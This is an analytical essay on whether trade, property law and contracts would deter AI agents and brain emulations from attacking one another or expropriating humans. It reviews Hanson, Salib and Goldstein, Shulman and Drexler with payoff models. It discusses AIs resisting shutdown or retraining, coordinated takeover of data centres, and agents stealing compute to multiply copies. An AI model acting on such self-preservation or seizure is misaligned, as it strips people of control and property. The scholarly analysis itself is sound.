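# Would Trade, Property Rights and Law Keep the Peace Among Many AI Agents?

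## The claim and the ideas behind it

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. If such agents become cheap and capable enough, a large part of the economy may consist of agents trading with one another. Some writers, including the economist Robin Hanson, expect such an economy to be mostly peaceful, even if many of the agents have goals that people do not share. In their view, each agent would be small relative to the whole economy and would support itself by trading under the property and contract law that people already use. An agent that tried to seize others' property would end up poorer than one that kept trading.

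Suppose five thousand AI agents keep books, translate documents, design circuits and collect debts. Each rents computing power, sells its work to other agents and to people, and pays its bills from an ordinary bank account. A translation agent finds a software flaw that would let it empty a bookkeeping agent's account. According to the claim, the translation agent would consider the consequences and leave the money alone, and nearly all the other agents would nearly always do the same. The claim also covers theft on a much larger scale, in which a thousand agents combine to take the data centres from the people who own them. Much of the interest in the subject comes from that possibility, because people would be among the property owners and might by then be the weakest of them.

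### Terms

Some of these arguments concern emulations, or ems, which are software copies of particular human brains that think and work as those people would. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write that a simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, while an emulation also has to reproduce their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. An em would therefore have human motives, including both the habit of keeping promises and the readiness to fight.

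Other arguments concern an AI-service economy, in which many specialised AI systems perform bounded tasks for sale and no single general agent is in charge. The best-known account of it is *Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer Drexler (2019), in which agents are one class of product among many services.

An attack is any attempt to seize, disable or destroy what another agent holds, by physical force or computer intrusion. Emptying the bookkeeper's account and bombing a data centre are both attacks, but driving a rival out of business with lower prices is not. Expropriation means taking property from its holder without consent or payment, by force or by a change of law, so people could lose everything they own even if no agent attacked another.

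A small actor is an agent that holds a small share of the economy's resources and so cannot defeat the rest. Agents that act together count as one actor, so ten thousand copies of one program that follow a single plan are one actor, which may not be small.

A property right is a claim, respected by other people or enforceable in court, to hold, use and sell a thing and to keep others away from it. A contract is a promise that a court will enforce. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) describe contracts as the law's basic tool for making a commitment credible, so that a buyer can pay first without worrying that the seller will take the money without delivering. Without such a tool, the parties face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both want fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it later.

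Third-party enforcement is punishment of a wrongdoer by someone other than the victim, such as a court, a state or other traders. The need for it has already come up among AI agents. In February 2026 an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, asked what happens when one agent pays another for a service and never receives it. The post, reproduced in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), was promoting an escrow scheme, where a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers. So it is poor evidence of what agents want, but it describes the problem correctly.

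### Three reasons not to attack

The claim combines three separate mechanisms: an attacker loses future trade, faces punishment from other parties, and weakens a convention that its own holdings depend on. Each mechanism needs different conditions and can work where the others fail.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people and AI systems would have reason to keep the peace if fighting meant losing valuable trade. They start from a world in which AI systems are property and cannot own anything or make a binding deal. People will want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from theirs, and the system has reason to resist. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from restraint but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. The two sides could then make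 many small exchanges that benefit both, and the expected total gain would eventually exceed anything either could get by destroying the other. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) applies similar reasoning to dealings among AI agents. Agents that depend on shared resources and future opportunities can have reasons to coordinate and keep commitments that they would lack in isolated transactions.

An attacker's lost-trade cost is the future gains it gives up, which depend on how hard the victim is to replace. Suppose the bookkeeper would save the translator $10 a month for a hundred months, or $1,000 ignoring interest, and has $200 in its account. If no other bookkeeper exists, stealing the $200 costs the translator $1,000. If a rival bookkeeper would save the translator $9.50 a month, the theft costs only 50 cents a month, or $50 in all, so it pays. This is a problem for the claim, because most partners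 are easy to replace in an economy of very many small, competing agents. Their small size makes each agent harmless to the whole, but it also means that an attacker loses little future trade by robbing one of them.

Punishment can fill that gap. If all the other traders punish a known thief by refusing to deal with it, the thief loses far more than one bookkeeper. This requires someone to detect the theft, trace it to the right agent and be strong enough to act. Hanson argues in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that the large-scale methods that have reduced war and theft over the last few centuries depend much more on making commitments and monitoring key acts than on empathy with distant strangers.

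Software may be harder to trace than people because a program may be able to change its name. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents still lack the systems of identity and registration that human markets rely on. Penalties also require a wrongdoer with something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties would hardly deter an AI system that already expects its owner to shut it down, so they want rights to come before duties.

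The third mechanism could protect property even when attacker and victim do not trade. The blogger guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other forty-nine American states do not expropriate Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in wealth outside federal property. They could amend the constitution, and they would win a civil war. guive's main answer is that total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere and cause an economic catastrophe. In this account, secure property is a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the others to do so. A coalition of AIs that robbed all human beings would leave each member wondering whether it was next. If the argument holds, this mechanism protects even people who live on rents and no longer do useful work, whom the lost-trade argument does not cover.

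Alaska is an imperfect test because other Americans care about Alaskans, as guive grants, and because a constitutional amendment is hard to pass whatever anyone thinks about property. The mechanism also requires agents to believe that they could be the next victim. guive names three conditions under which that belief would fail: one AI is so far ahead that no other agent matters, AIs coordinate almost perfectly, or a new convention lets AIs keep their property while people lose theirs. An agent that trusts such a convention to hold has little to fear from helping to take people's property. guive thinks all three conditions are unlikely if AI develops gradually and in many varieties.

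### Montesquieu, Kant and Angell

The thesis that trade and open markets make war between trading parties less likely is known as the commercial peace. The French political philosopher Montesquieu gave two reasons for it in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). Commerce softens manners, because it spreads knowledge of how other nations live and lets people compare. It also creates interdependence, meaning that each party would lose if trade ended, because one nation has an interest in buying and the other in selling. Software agents have no manners to soften unless they are emulations of human minds, so the argument about AI has to rest on interdependence. Montesquieu added a caveat to this second reason that modern users of the argument tend to leave out. He wrote that the spirit of commerce unites nations but does not unite individuals in the same way, and that where people are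 moved only by that spirit, they put a price on even the smallest acts of humanity. He did credit it with producing a sense of exact justice, opposed to banditry. The caveat is still relevant to AI because the agents in the imagined economy resemble his individuals more than his nations.

In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of his 1795 essay on perpetual peace, Immanuel Kant called the spirit of commerce incompatible with war and expected it to prevail in every state sooner or later. He thought the power of money, perhaps the most dependable power a state has, would push governments towards peace without any moral motive. An earlier passage is closer to the claim about AI. Kant held that the problem of setting up a state is soluble "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". Each devil would like to exempt himself from the law, but a good constitution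 sets these wishes against one another until the devils behave in public as if they had no such wishes. This argument relies on punishment and coercive law within a state, whereas his remarks on commerce concern states with no court above them. An economy of AI agents would be inside a legal order for as long as that order could coerce them. Kant did not think the tendency towards peace was certain enough to predict the future, but he thought it certain enough to make working for peace a duty.

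The English journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910), expanded from his 1909 pamphlet *Europe's Optical Illusion*, that conquest does not enrich the conqueror. In his view, wealth in an advanced economy rests on credit and commercial contract. A conqueror who confiscates property destroys that credit, and because finance crosses borders, his own country loses wealth too. If he respects property, the inhabitants keep what they had and he gains nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace, Angell wrote, no individual German got a single mark's worth of Alsatian property, and Londoners would be no richer if the City of London annexed the county of Hertford. He also observed that investors trusted small states with almost no army. Belgian three per cent bonds stood at 96, while German ones stood at 82.

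Angell's reasoning anticipates guive's, but in Angell's version the damage comes from the way credit works, regardless of who people believe the next victim will be. This difference matters for AI because a conqueror who wants machines, land or electricity, and has no use for the victim's credit, escapes much of the damage. Angell claimed only that war was futile, not that it was impossible, so the outbreak of war in 1914 does not by itself refute him.

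### Fewer conflicts or smaller ones

"Mostly peaceful" can mean that attacks are rare or that they do little damage, and something that achieves one may not achieve the other. In an invented economy with a thousand thefts a year, each destroying a millionth of all wealth, theft destroys 0.1 per cent of wealth a year. If there is also a one in a hundred chance each year of a war that destroys half of all wealth, the expected yearly loss from war is 0.5 per cent. A police force that stops nine thefts in ten would prevent almost 90 per cent of conflicts but reduce the total expected loss only from 0.6 to 0.51 per cent.

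The three mechanisms differ in how well they deter attacks of different sizes. Punishment works best on small attacks, because the enforcers have to be stronger than the attacker. Salib and Goldstein accept that contracts have this limit. Courts can enforce an exchange of computing power for a medicine, but an agreement between people and AIs not to destroy each other is worth little as a contract, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. They hope that the accumulated value of the small exchanges will deter the large attack, which the courts cannot do.

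The shared convention, by contrast, deters mass seizure more than small theft. One emptied bank account does not shake anyone's faith in banks, so the convention gives the translator almost no reason to hold back, while a mass seizure in plain view would threaten everyone who owns anything. The threat of lost trade falls somewhere between. An agent loses little by robbing one replaceable partner and a great deal by ruining thousands at once, though it also stands to gain more. Strong enforcement may even make the rare conflict worse, because a single authority able to stop every theft is also the most valuable thing in the economy to capture.

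### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can check the claim against the economy it describes, because that economy does not exist and emulations are far off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes in any organism, even a worm. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

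Some AI agents now pay for things. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, counted more than 138 million agent payments on one public ledger, Base. According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), which summarises the same research, 87 per cent of those payments were for ten cents or less. The largest category was running AI models, so agents already rent computing power in small amounts. Other ledgers bring the total to over 165 million payments worth more than $50 million, an average of about 30 cents each.

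Those agents are spending other people's money. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, writes that they have no legal identity of their own and cannot hold assets or receive payment directly. An agent that owns nothing cannot fear losing its property, so if it refrains from theft today, that is little evidence of whether owning property would keep it peaceful.

The remaining evidence comes from related cases. Scenario arguments start with assumptions about ems or AI services and work out what would follow. Formal models show which conditions make attack unprofitable, but not that those conditions will hold. Statistics on trade and war are plentiful, but they cover states, which are few, long-lived and hard to replace. History includes profitable conquests, merchants who kept order without a state, and trading companies with their own armies. Experimenters can put people or present-day AI systems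 into small economies where theft is possible, with low stakes and for short periods. Researchers can also directly observe the conduct and legal position of deployed agents.

Most of this evidence comes from people and the institutions they built for themselves. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) warns that such institutions rest on assumptions about who takes part in them. A person's identity, memory, authority and ownership go together, but the designer of an artificial agent can assign each one separately. A copy of an agent may then remember a deal while the debt stays with another account.

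## Scenario arguments about emulations and AI services

In a scenario argument, a writer assumes some future technology and works out how its users, or the machines themselves, would behave. Robin Hanson has made an unusually detailed argument of this kind about a society of artificial minds. He relies on law, much more than on the minds' values, to keep the peace.

### Choosing a country to retire in

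In 2009 Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they would like. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots that would rank below people and be easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, most of the two dozen experts would accept powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson believed both groups had missed the larger issue.

Suppose you had to leave your country and pick another. You would want one that paid for your skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check. You would hardly look for one whose people were stupid and sickly, and you probably would not study a survey of their values. If you were retiring, the demand for your skills would matter less, but you would still want to be safe from theft and violence.

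Hanson compares people in an early period, when robots are not vastly more capable than they are, to the working migrant. These people need robots that make productive partners and accept a common law for settling disputes. He compares people in a later period, when they have little to sell and live on what they own, to the retiree. They mostly need robots that are law-abiding enough to respect property. Hanson thinks people could have a long and prosperous future if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with people.

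The argument depends heavily on that last condition. A retiree abroad is fairly safe because the courts that protect her house also protect her neighbours' houses. But a country can pass laws that apply only to foreign owners. If it does, she can sell her house and move, or ask her own government for help. People who share a planet with far more capable robots might have neither option.

Law is also hard to separate from values. If builders can make a robot that wants to obey the law, they can presumably make it want other things too. If a robot obeys only because obeying serves its other goals, nobody needs to know what those goals are, but it will stop obeying when obedience no longer serves them. One clear advantage of law is that outsiders can check compliance. An inspector can find out whether a factory gave its workers their breaks, but she could hardly find out whether the owner's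 decisions about breaks gave proper weight to everything people care about. Most people would be in the same position with an AI system that somebody else had built.

### War among emulations

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes a society of emulations (ems). He assumes employers can copy ems cheaply and that a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person. Competition among copies pushes almost all wages to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, and the economy doubles about once a month. All the copies of one original human make up a clan, and the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. Most ems live in a few big city-states. The era might last a year or two, which typical ems would experience as millennia.

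Hanson thinks that law would be easier in some respects. A court could consult archived copies of an em to learn what it knew or intended. Surveillance and tiny identity tags would help to protect property. The police could use short-lived copies to search private records and report only the crimes they found. Clans would be liable for what their members did, which helps with two weaknesses of punishment mentioned earlier, because a clan could still be made to pay if the thief changed its name or expected to be deleted soon. Hanson allows that slavery is possible, but argues that it would bring little profit because an em's wage would barely exceed the cost of running it. Most ems would worry more about mind-theft, the theft of a copy of their mental state.

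He does not predict peace, however. His summary of the chapter on conflict lists reasons to expect more war and reasons to expect less. The ems' poverty suggests more war, while their age suggests less. They need not fear death but would fear war's destruction. He also writes, "Big cities suggest fewer small wars, but more big wars." So conflicts could become rarer while the total damage grew.

Some data support the point about age. Hanson (2001), in *World Peace, Thanks To Old Men?*, drew on a comparison by Christian Mesquida and Neil Weiner of combat deaths in 88 countries between 1980 and 1993. They measured youth as the number of men aged 15 to 29 for every hundred men aged 30 or more. Reading from their graph, Hanson estimated that median war casualties fall by a factor of two to three when that number falls by ten. He suggested that young men have an evolved tendency to fight for mates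 and for the resources that attract them. Most working ems would have a subjective age of 50 or more, so if he is right they should be calmer than a young population. It is unknown whether this holds for old minds living at subsistence. In the same article Hanson remarked that a nation's dependence on trade did not seem to have much to do with war, which may be one reason he hopes law, rather than the cost of lost trade, will keep the peace.

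Hanson expects biological humans to start out owning everything and to live on their investments. He points out that we do not kill today's retirees and take their possessions, partly because we have social ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial order that everyone relies on. The threat to that order is also guive's reason for thinking Alaska safe. Hanson writes only that ems "may be reluctant" to expropriate or exterminate people. Even this depends on ems using the same institutions as people, or closely connected ones, and keeping many direct ties to people. These ties look fragile because an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience a one-minute wait for a person's answer as almost seventeen hours.

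The difference in speed creates a further problem. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thought that human-like ems would probably do terrible things to the first generation of people who met them. In a longer Econlib post, he supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity. Because ems live through millennia in one human year, he puts the chance per human year at around 40 per cent, which is correct if about a hundred generations pass in a year. The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, and the calculation treats each generation's risk as independent, although a convention that has lasted for fifty generations may be more stable than a new one. Still, to keep the risk to people at 1 per cent a year over a hundred generations, each generation's risk could be no more than about one in ten thousand. A legal order that seemed very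 stable to the ems might therefore last less than a few decades in human time.

### Would copies act as one?

Copies that follow one plan count as a single actor, however many there are. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour such groups. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

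A copy might accept deletion if, like some people, it agrees with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not being the same individual. On that view, an employer who deletes an em and starts a copy saved the night before does it no more harm than a night of drinking that it cannot remember. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. A copy that cares about its own survival might still give it up for a cause. Shulman's example is a soldier who would die for her country and might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her life's projects.

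Groups like this would also be more productive. An employer could save an em at its sharpest, run a copy on a short task, then delete that copy and start a fresh one. A superorganism could train thousands of copies in different ways and keep the best. It could also test copies for loyalty and delete them before their values drifted. When wages barely cover the rent on hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others. Ems that refuse deletion can then no longer afford to run. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that banned these practices might fall far behind its rivals.

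Shulman then imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. If the inhabitants care about their own survival, the attack is a disaster for them even if it succeeds. A superorganism would see the same losses as no worse than everyday deletion and replacement, because it could make new members as it built new hardware with the spoils. If its economy also fell to a tenth of its size and then doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months.

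The example works much less well with more than two powers. With two equal powers, the attacker goes from holding half the world to holding all of it. But if a third power of the same size stays out of the fight, the attacker ends up, leaving spoils aside, with a tenth of its old strength beside an intact rival. Its share of the world falls from 33 per cent to 9, and it will not catch up if both then grow at the same rate. So indifference to death makes a first strike attractive mainly when no other power is left to profit from the attacker's weakness.

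Shulman does not expect endless war either. A ruling superorganism could staff its army and police with copies of one trusted mind and replace each copy before its loyalties changed. Two rival powers could send out joint inspection teams of copies from both sides, each able to raise the alarm independently. The powers could regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state to keep them from carrying secrets home. Such inspections would largely solve the commitment problem between the two powers. Shulman thinks that these arrangements could grow into a singleton, a single authority able to govern the whole world. It might enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, and either could be peaceful, but one very large actor would be keeping the peace.

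In his reply, the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires shared values. Evolution and business competition have both produced a good deal of loyalty within families, teams and firms, but much less within nations. He thinks this is because the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, and their values may drift apart as they do. Finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of effort. Making every worker a brief copy of one central em would prevent drift, but then nobody could easily merge what the copies had learned in different jobs. The em that was best on average might also be much worse at each job than a specialist.

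Hanson argues that property, contract and trade can provide most of the gains Shulman describes more easily. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and they did not need to share values with their neighbours to accept this. An em could agree before its creation to start life with certain resources and to end it when it could no longer pay. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them. Once those rights exist, applying them among copies of the same em takes little extra effort. He concludes that Shulman has shown at most that em organisations would be somewhat larger than ours.

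Hanson has the better argument against a world-sized superorganism, because keeping values aligned gets harder with scale and Shulman does not show that the benefits grow as fast. His reply gives much weaker support to the premise that actors stay small. By 2016 he was describing a world in which most ems are temporary copies that do not regard deletion as death, so he had accepted much of Shulman's account of em psychology. Each of his thousand top clans would receive, on average, at most a tenth of a per cent of wages, which is small. But he also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible than they are today, shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics, and a few city-states to hold most of the population. Five equal city-states would have 20 per cent each. With so few, we cannot assume that the others will always be able and willing to punish one of them.

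Both men also assume that copies will cooperate in their own deletion. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason magazine's review of Hanson's book, calls deletion a potentially huge source of conflict, since each copy would be a fully aware mind, but adds that a copy with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan a revolt. Resistance would make superorganisms harder to build, but it would also make Hanson's contracts for short lives harder to enforce.

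### If attackers usually win

Property law does little to protect owners who cannot keep thieves out of their computers. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in processor time in practice. If processor time is easy to steal, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. The balance between attackers and defenders in computer security may therefore matter as much as property law.

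An em needs processor time as a person needs food and a body, and it can use spare time to run more copies of itself. Suppose an em's monthly wage just covers the rent on its machine. If it spends a month trying to break into other machines, it gives up income equal to one month's rent. If it has a one in ten chance of capturing a machine, then, leaving punishment aside, theft earns more than honest work when the em expects to keep the stolen machine for more than ten months. Better security lowers the chance of success, and better policing shortens the time the thief keeps the machine. If both are poor, theft spreads because it earns more than work.

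A captured machine can also run another copy of the thief, which can go after the next machine, so a small actor can grow. Its neighbours know this and have a reason to strike first, before somebody else's copies reach them. Those who would rather not fight can put themselves under the protection of a large power with good defences. Either way, a few large blocs replace the many small traders, and Shulman's first strike becomes a serious option.

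Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start. They tentatively favour open research, which they think makes emulation safer, unless the computers running emulations cannot be kept secure, in which case it may make emulation more dangerous.

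### Services, growth and the motive to seize

Most of the systems in Drexler's AI-service economy would lack the human ambitions that emulations have. *Reframing Superintelligence* describes companies automating AI research until they can produce a service for almost any task, including developing new services. Each service would have limited time and resources for its job. A client could buy a bridge design from one system and pay other systems, built separately, to check it. A translation service with no aims beyond translating its document has no reason to steal from another system, whether or not the law forbids it.

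In Drexler's picture, the motive for an attack would come mainly from the people and governments that buy these services, who still have their own aims and could order one. He counts such misuse among the dangers. He also accepts that someone may build an agent with broad goals of its own, but argues that a world already equipped with very capable security services need not be vulnerable to it.

Drexler has a separate argument about those owners, which he calls Paretotopian. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and Drexler thinks advanced AI could bring such changes on an enormous scale. If everyone stands to become vastly richer, rivals can gain much from a secure division of the growth and comparatively little from taking one another's share.

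Suppose two rivals each own half of an economy of 1 unit, and AI will make the economy a thousand times larger if they keep the peace. Each rival's resources would then grow from 0.5 to 500 units. Suppose also that each rival's utility, meaning how much it values what it has, is the natural logarithm of its resources, so every doubling adds the same utility. The growth would add ln(500/0.5), or about 6.9, to each rival's utility. Taking the other half as well would raise a rival's resources from 500 to 1,000 units, which adds only ln(2), or about 0.7. If a failed attack would leave the attacker with its original 0.5 units, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 91 per cent.

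The prize is no less attractive than before, though, since taking the other half of the original economy, from 0.5 to 1, was also worth 0.7. A fighter now has much more to lose, because war would forfeit the growth. But that protection may be gone once both sides have their 500 units. If an attacker would lose 90 per cent of its holdings by failing, it needs a 77 per cent chance of success, whether it holds 500 units or 0.5. The Paretotopian argument is therefore strongest before the growth, when rivals are deciding whether to share it or fight over it. It would also protect the peace afterwards only if the owners valued extra wealth even less than the logarithm implies.

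The argument fails for an agent that values resources linearly, so that each extra unit is worth as much as the last. For that agent, growth from 0.5 to 500 is worth 499.5 and taking the other half is worth another 500, so it would attack at roughly even odds. An agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible values resources this way, since every copy needs hardware, and competition at subsistence wages favours lineages that fill every spare machine with copies. Most people probably value resources closer to logarithmically, at least for their own consumption. Growth might therefore make peace attractive to the human owners of an AI economy but not to all the agents in it. The linear agents would hold back only if their chance of winning was poor, which again depends on whether they stay small.

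### How far to trust a scenario

Hanson acknowledges that his forecasts are uncertain. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent in any case. Alexander thinks even a careful forecaster should worry about the record of past forecasts. Hanson cites the engineer John Watkins as a success for his attempt in 1900 to describe life a century later. Alexander counts 28 predictions by Watkins and judges only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted telephones that could call anywhere in the world, but wrongly predicted that English would drop the letters C, X and Q.

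Alexander blames that last mistake on assuming that competition will make people adopt the most efficient arrangement, a habit he also finds in Hanson. This matters for the argument about peace because one arrangement Hanson expects is an efficient legal system that protects everyone. Hanson's own career offers some evidence against the assumption. For decades, and with mixed success, he has promoted prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. If good institutions spread that slowly among people, ems might spend many of their generations under bad ones.

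Caplan argues that Hanson's conclusions do not follow from his premises. He asks why employers who can choose whom to copy would not choose the humblest and most obedient workers. He thinks such ems would pose no serious threat to anyone, and he expects violence only if ems are as human as Hanson makes them. Under Caplan's assumption about hiring, Hanson's society of self-governing clans becomes one of docile servants, and peace depends on the workers' characters instead of on law.

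He also dismisses monthly doubling, citing zoning, scarce natural resources and other bottlenecks, and would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. At twice today's rate, the economy would double about every seven and a half years. Shulman's attacker would then need 25 years, instead of three months, to recover from its losses, and would be weak throughout.

Hanson answered that most of his predictions would remain true even if Caplan's main criticisms were correct. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan describes how Hanson challenged him to test this on five pages chosen at random. The predictions on those pages can't be checked against the facts yet, but we can ask which would still hold if a premise were false. Hanson's assumption that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived already looks wrong, because AI agents now do skilled work and nobody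 has emulated even a worm.

If AI agents are not copies of human minds, there is no reason to expect them to have the calm of older ems or their social ties to people. The advantages of copying would remain, as would the danger from easy theft of computing power and from agents that live through many generations in one human year, because none of these depends on human psychology. Clan liability, which favors peace, has a counterpart in making owners pay for the damage their agents do. An agent that owns property would also still have a reason to keep the courts working, as long as it would lose more than it gained by breaking them.

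## Models of trade as a reason not to attack

Whether an attacker would lose more than it gained depends on numbers that a formal model makes explicit. Salib and Goldstein built such a model for conflict between people and AI systems. Neither side in it cares about the other's welfare, so they would keep the peace only out of self-interest.

### From fighting to trading

The model has two players, humans and AIs, and starts in a world where AIs have no legal rights. Each player can attack the other or ignore it. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, because a wounded opponent could regroup and strike back. Humans attack by shutting AIs down or retraining them, and AIs attack by taking power from humans. The payoffs are as follows.

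| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker. So both attack, and they end up with a total of 2,000 when they could have had 6,000. The exact figures are arbitrary, but they reflect the assumptions that striking first is an advantage and that war destroys resources. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib told the podcaster Filan that the model covers only AIs of middling strength. People can switch off a weak system without risk, and a very strong one could win with almost no losses.

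Salib and Goldstein show that a legal ban on deleting AIs would be a fragile way to stop the fighting. Suppose humans make the AIs work for them and leave them a share of the 5,000 that a one-sided attack is worth. The AIs will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and humans will insist on more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. Both would accept a split of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for the humans. But if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, no split would work, because the two sides need more than 4,000 between them.

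Trade increases the two sides' combined payoff. In a single sale, each side gets 3 if both perform. If one side takes the goods or the money and gives nothing back, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If neither performs, each keeps what it had, worth 1. Both are therefore tempted to cheat. If a court makes a cheat pay compensation, cheating brings only 2, so both perform.

A court can enforce a small contract, such as one that trades a cancer treatment for computing power, if it will hear an AI's claim. But if one side broke a promise not to destroy the other, no court would survive to enforce it, so Salib and Goldstein rely on a long series of small contracts.

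In the full game, each side chooses in every round whether to trade or attack. Each round of trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, a trader has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would then do best to keep honouring their contracts. They also cite studies in which trading partners fought less.

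### How patient the traders must be

That calculation treats a later gain as equal to a gain today. Most agents would rather have the gain now, if only because trade might stop before the later one arrives. Economists represent this preference with a discount factor, d, which is a number between 0 and 1. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a gain by d. Endless trade at 3 a round is then worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + ..., which equals 3/(1 − d). This is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994.

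Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would in general simply mean more rounds, but this is true only when d is above the threshold. At d = 0.9995, trade overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds instead of the 1,667 needed without discounting. At d = 0.999, even trade that lasts for ever is worth only 3,000, which is less than attacking, so no number of rounds is enough.

The patience this requires depends on the length of a round. If the two sides trade every day, a discount factor of 0.9994 means that a gain a year from now is worth about 80 per cent of the same gain today, and many investors are more patient than that. If they trade once a month, the figure is over 99 per cent, and few investors are that patient. The risk that trade will end early also lowers the discount factor. An AI that sees one chance in a thousand each round that a better AI will take its customers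 has a discount factor of at most 0.999, however patient it is, and with the payoffs in the model it would attack.

The count of 1,667 rounds also depends on a rule that an attack fixes the attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when it happens, so the attacker in effect gives back everything it has earned from trade. This rule is strange because a real attacker would keep at least some of its earnings. For example, a patient cured by an AI stays cured after a war with AIs begins.

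Only the trade still to come deters an attack, as the example in Salib and Goldstein's appendix shows. The game there lasts three rounds. A round of trade brings each side 4, and attacking a peaceful partner brings 10. Three rounds of trade bring 12, which is more than 10, but a player that traded twice, kept its 8 and then attacked would have 18. Its partner can foresee this and would attack a round earlier, and by the same reasoning both would attack in the first round. Elsewhere, Salib and Goldstein do say that cooperation requires a game with no fixed last round. Even in such a game, a long history of trade does not make two sides any safer if they expect the trade to end soon.

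### A game of trust

Even very patient players might fight. Both trade if each expects the other to, because endless trade is worth more than 5,000, but both attack if each expects an attack, because 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and call the game a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. They argue that the players should settle on trade, because it pays more and is also the better choice for a player unsure what the other will do.

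Whether trading is the better bet depends on how much the trade is worth. Suppose it is worth V, and a player thinks the other will attack with probability q. Trading then yields (1 − q)V on average, and attacking yields 5,000(1 − q) + 1,000q, so trading is better only if q is below (V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000). When V is 5,001, just past the 1,667 rounds, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attacked is enough to make attacking the better choice. When V is 6,000, the player can accept up to a 50 per cent chance, and when V is 50,000, it should trade unless it is about 98 per cent sure of an attack. Salib and Goldstein are therefore right about long and rich trading relationships, but a relationship worth barely more than an attack does almost nothing to stop a player from attacking out of fear.

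In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) thinks a few states could easily solve a stag hunt by talking. In this version, though, a player who plans to attack also wants the other to trade, because it then gets 5,000 instead of 1,000, so it would make the same promises as an honest player. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for a signal that requires the sender to give something up. They suggest that people give AIs rights while the AIs are still weak, because people would then be giving up their ability to keep everything those AIs produce.

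### A thief among a thousand traders

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. They think this may be realistic when the first human-level system appears, since its copies might share goals and coordinate. But this assumption poorly describes an economy of many small agents. An attack ends all trade in their two-player game, whereas a thief in a large market can keep trading with everyone it has not robbed.

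In an invented example, a thousand agents all trade with one another. Each agent gains 0.1 a round from each partner. With a discount factor of 0.99, each partner is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10 in total. One agent has a chance to steal the 100 that another holds.

| Partners who stop trading with the thief | Trade lost | Net gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|
| The victim only | 10 | 90 |
| The victim and 9 others | 100 | 0 |
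| The victim and 99 others | 1,000 | −900 |
| All 999 | 9,990 | −9,890 |

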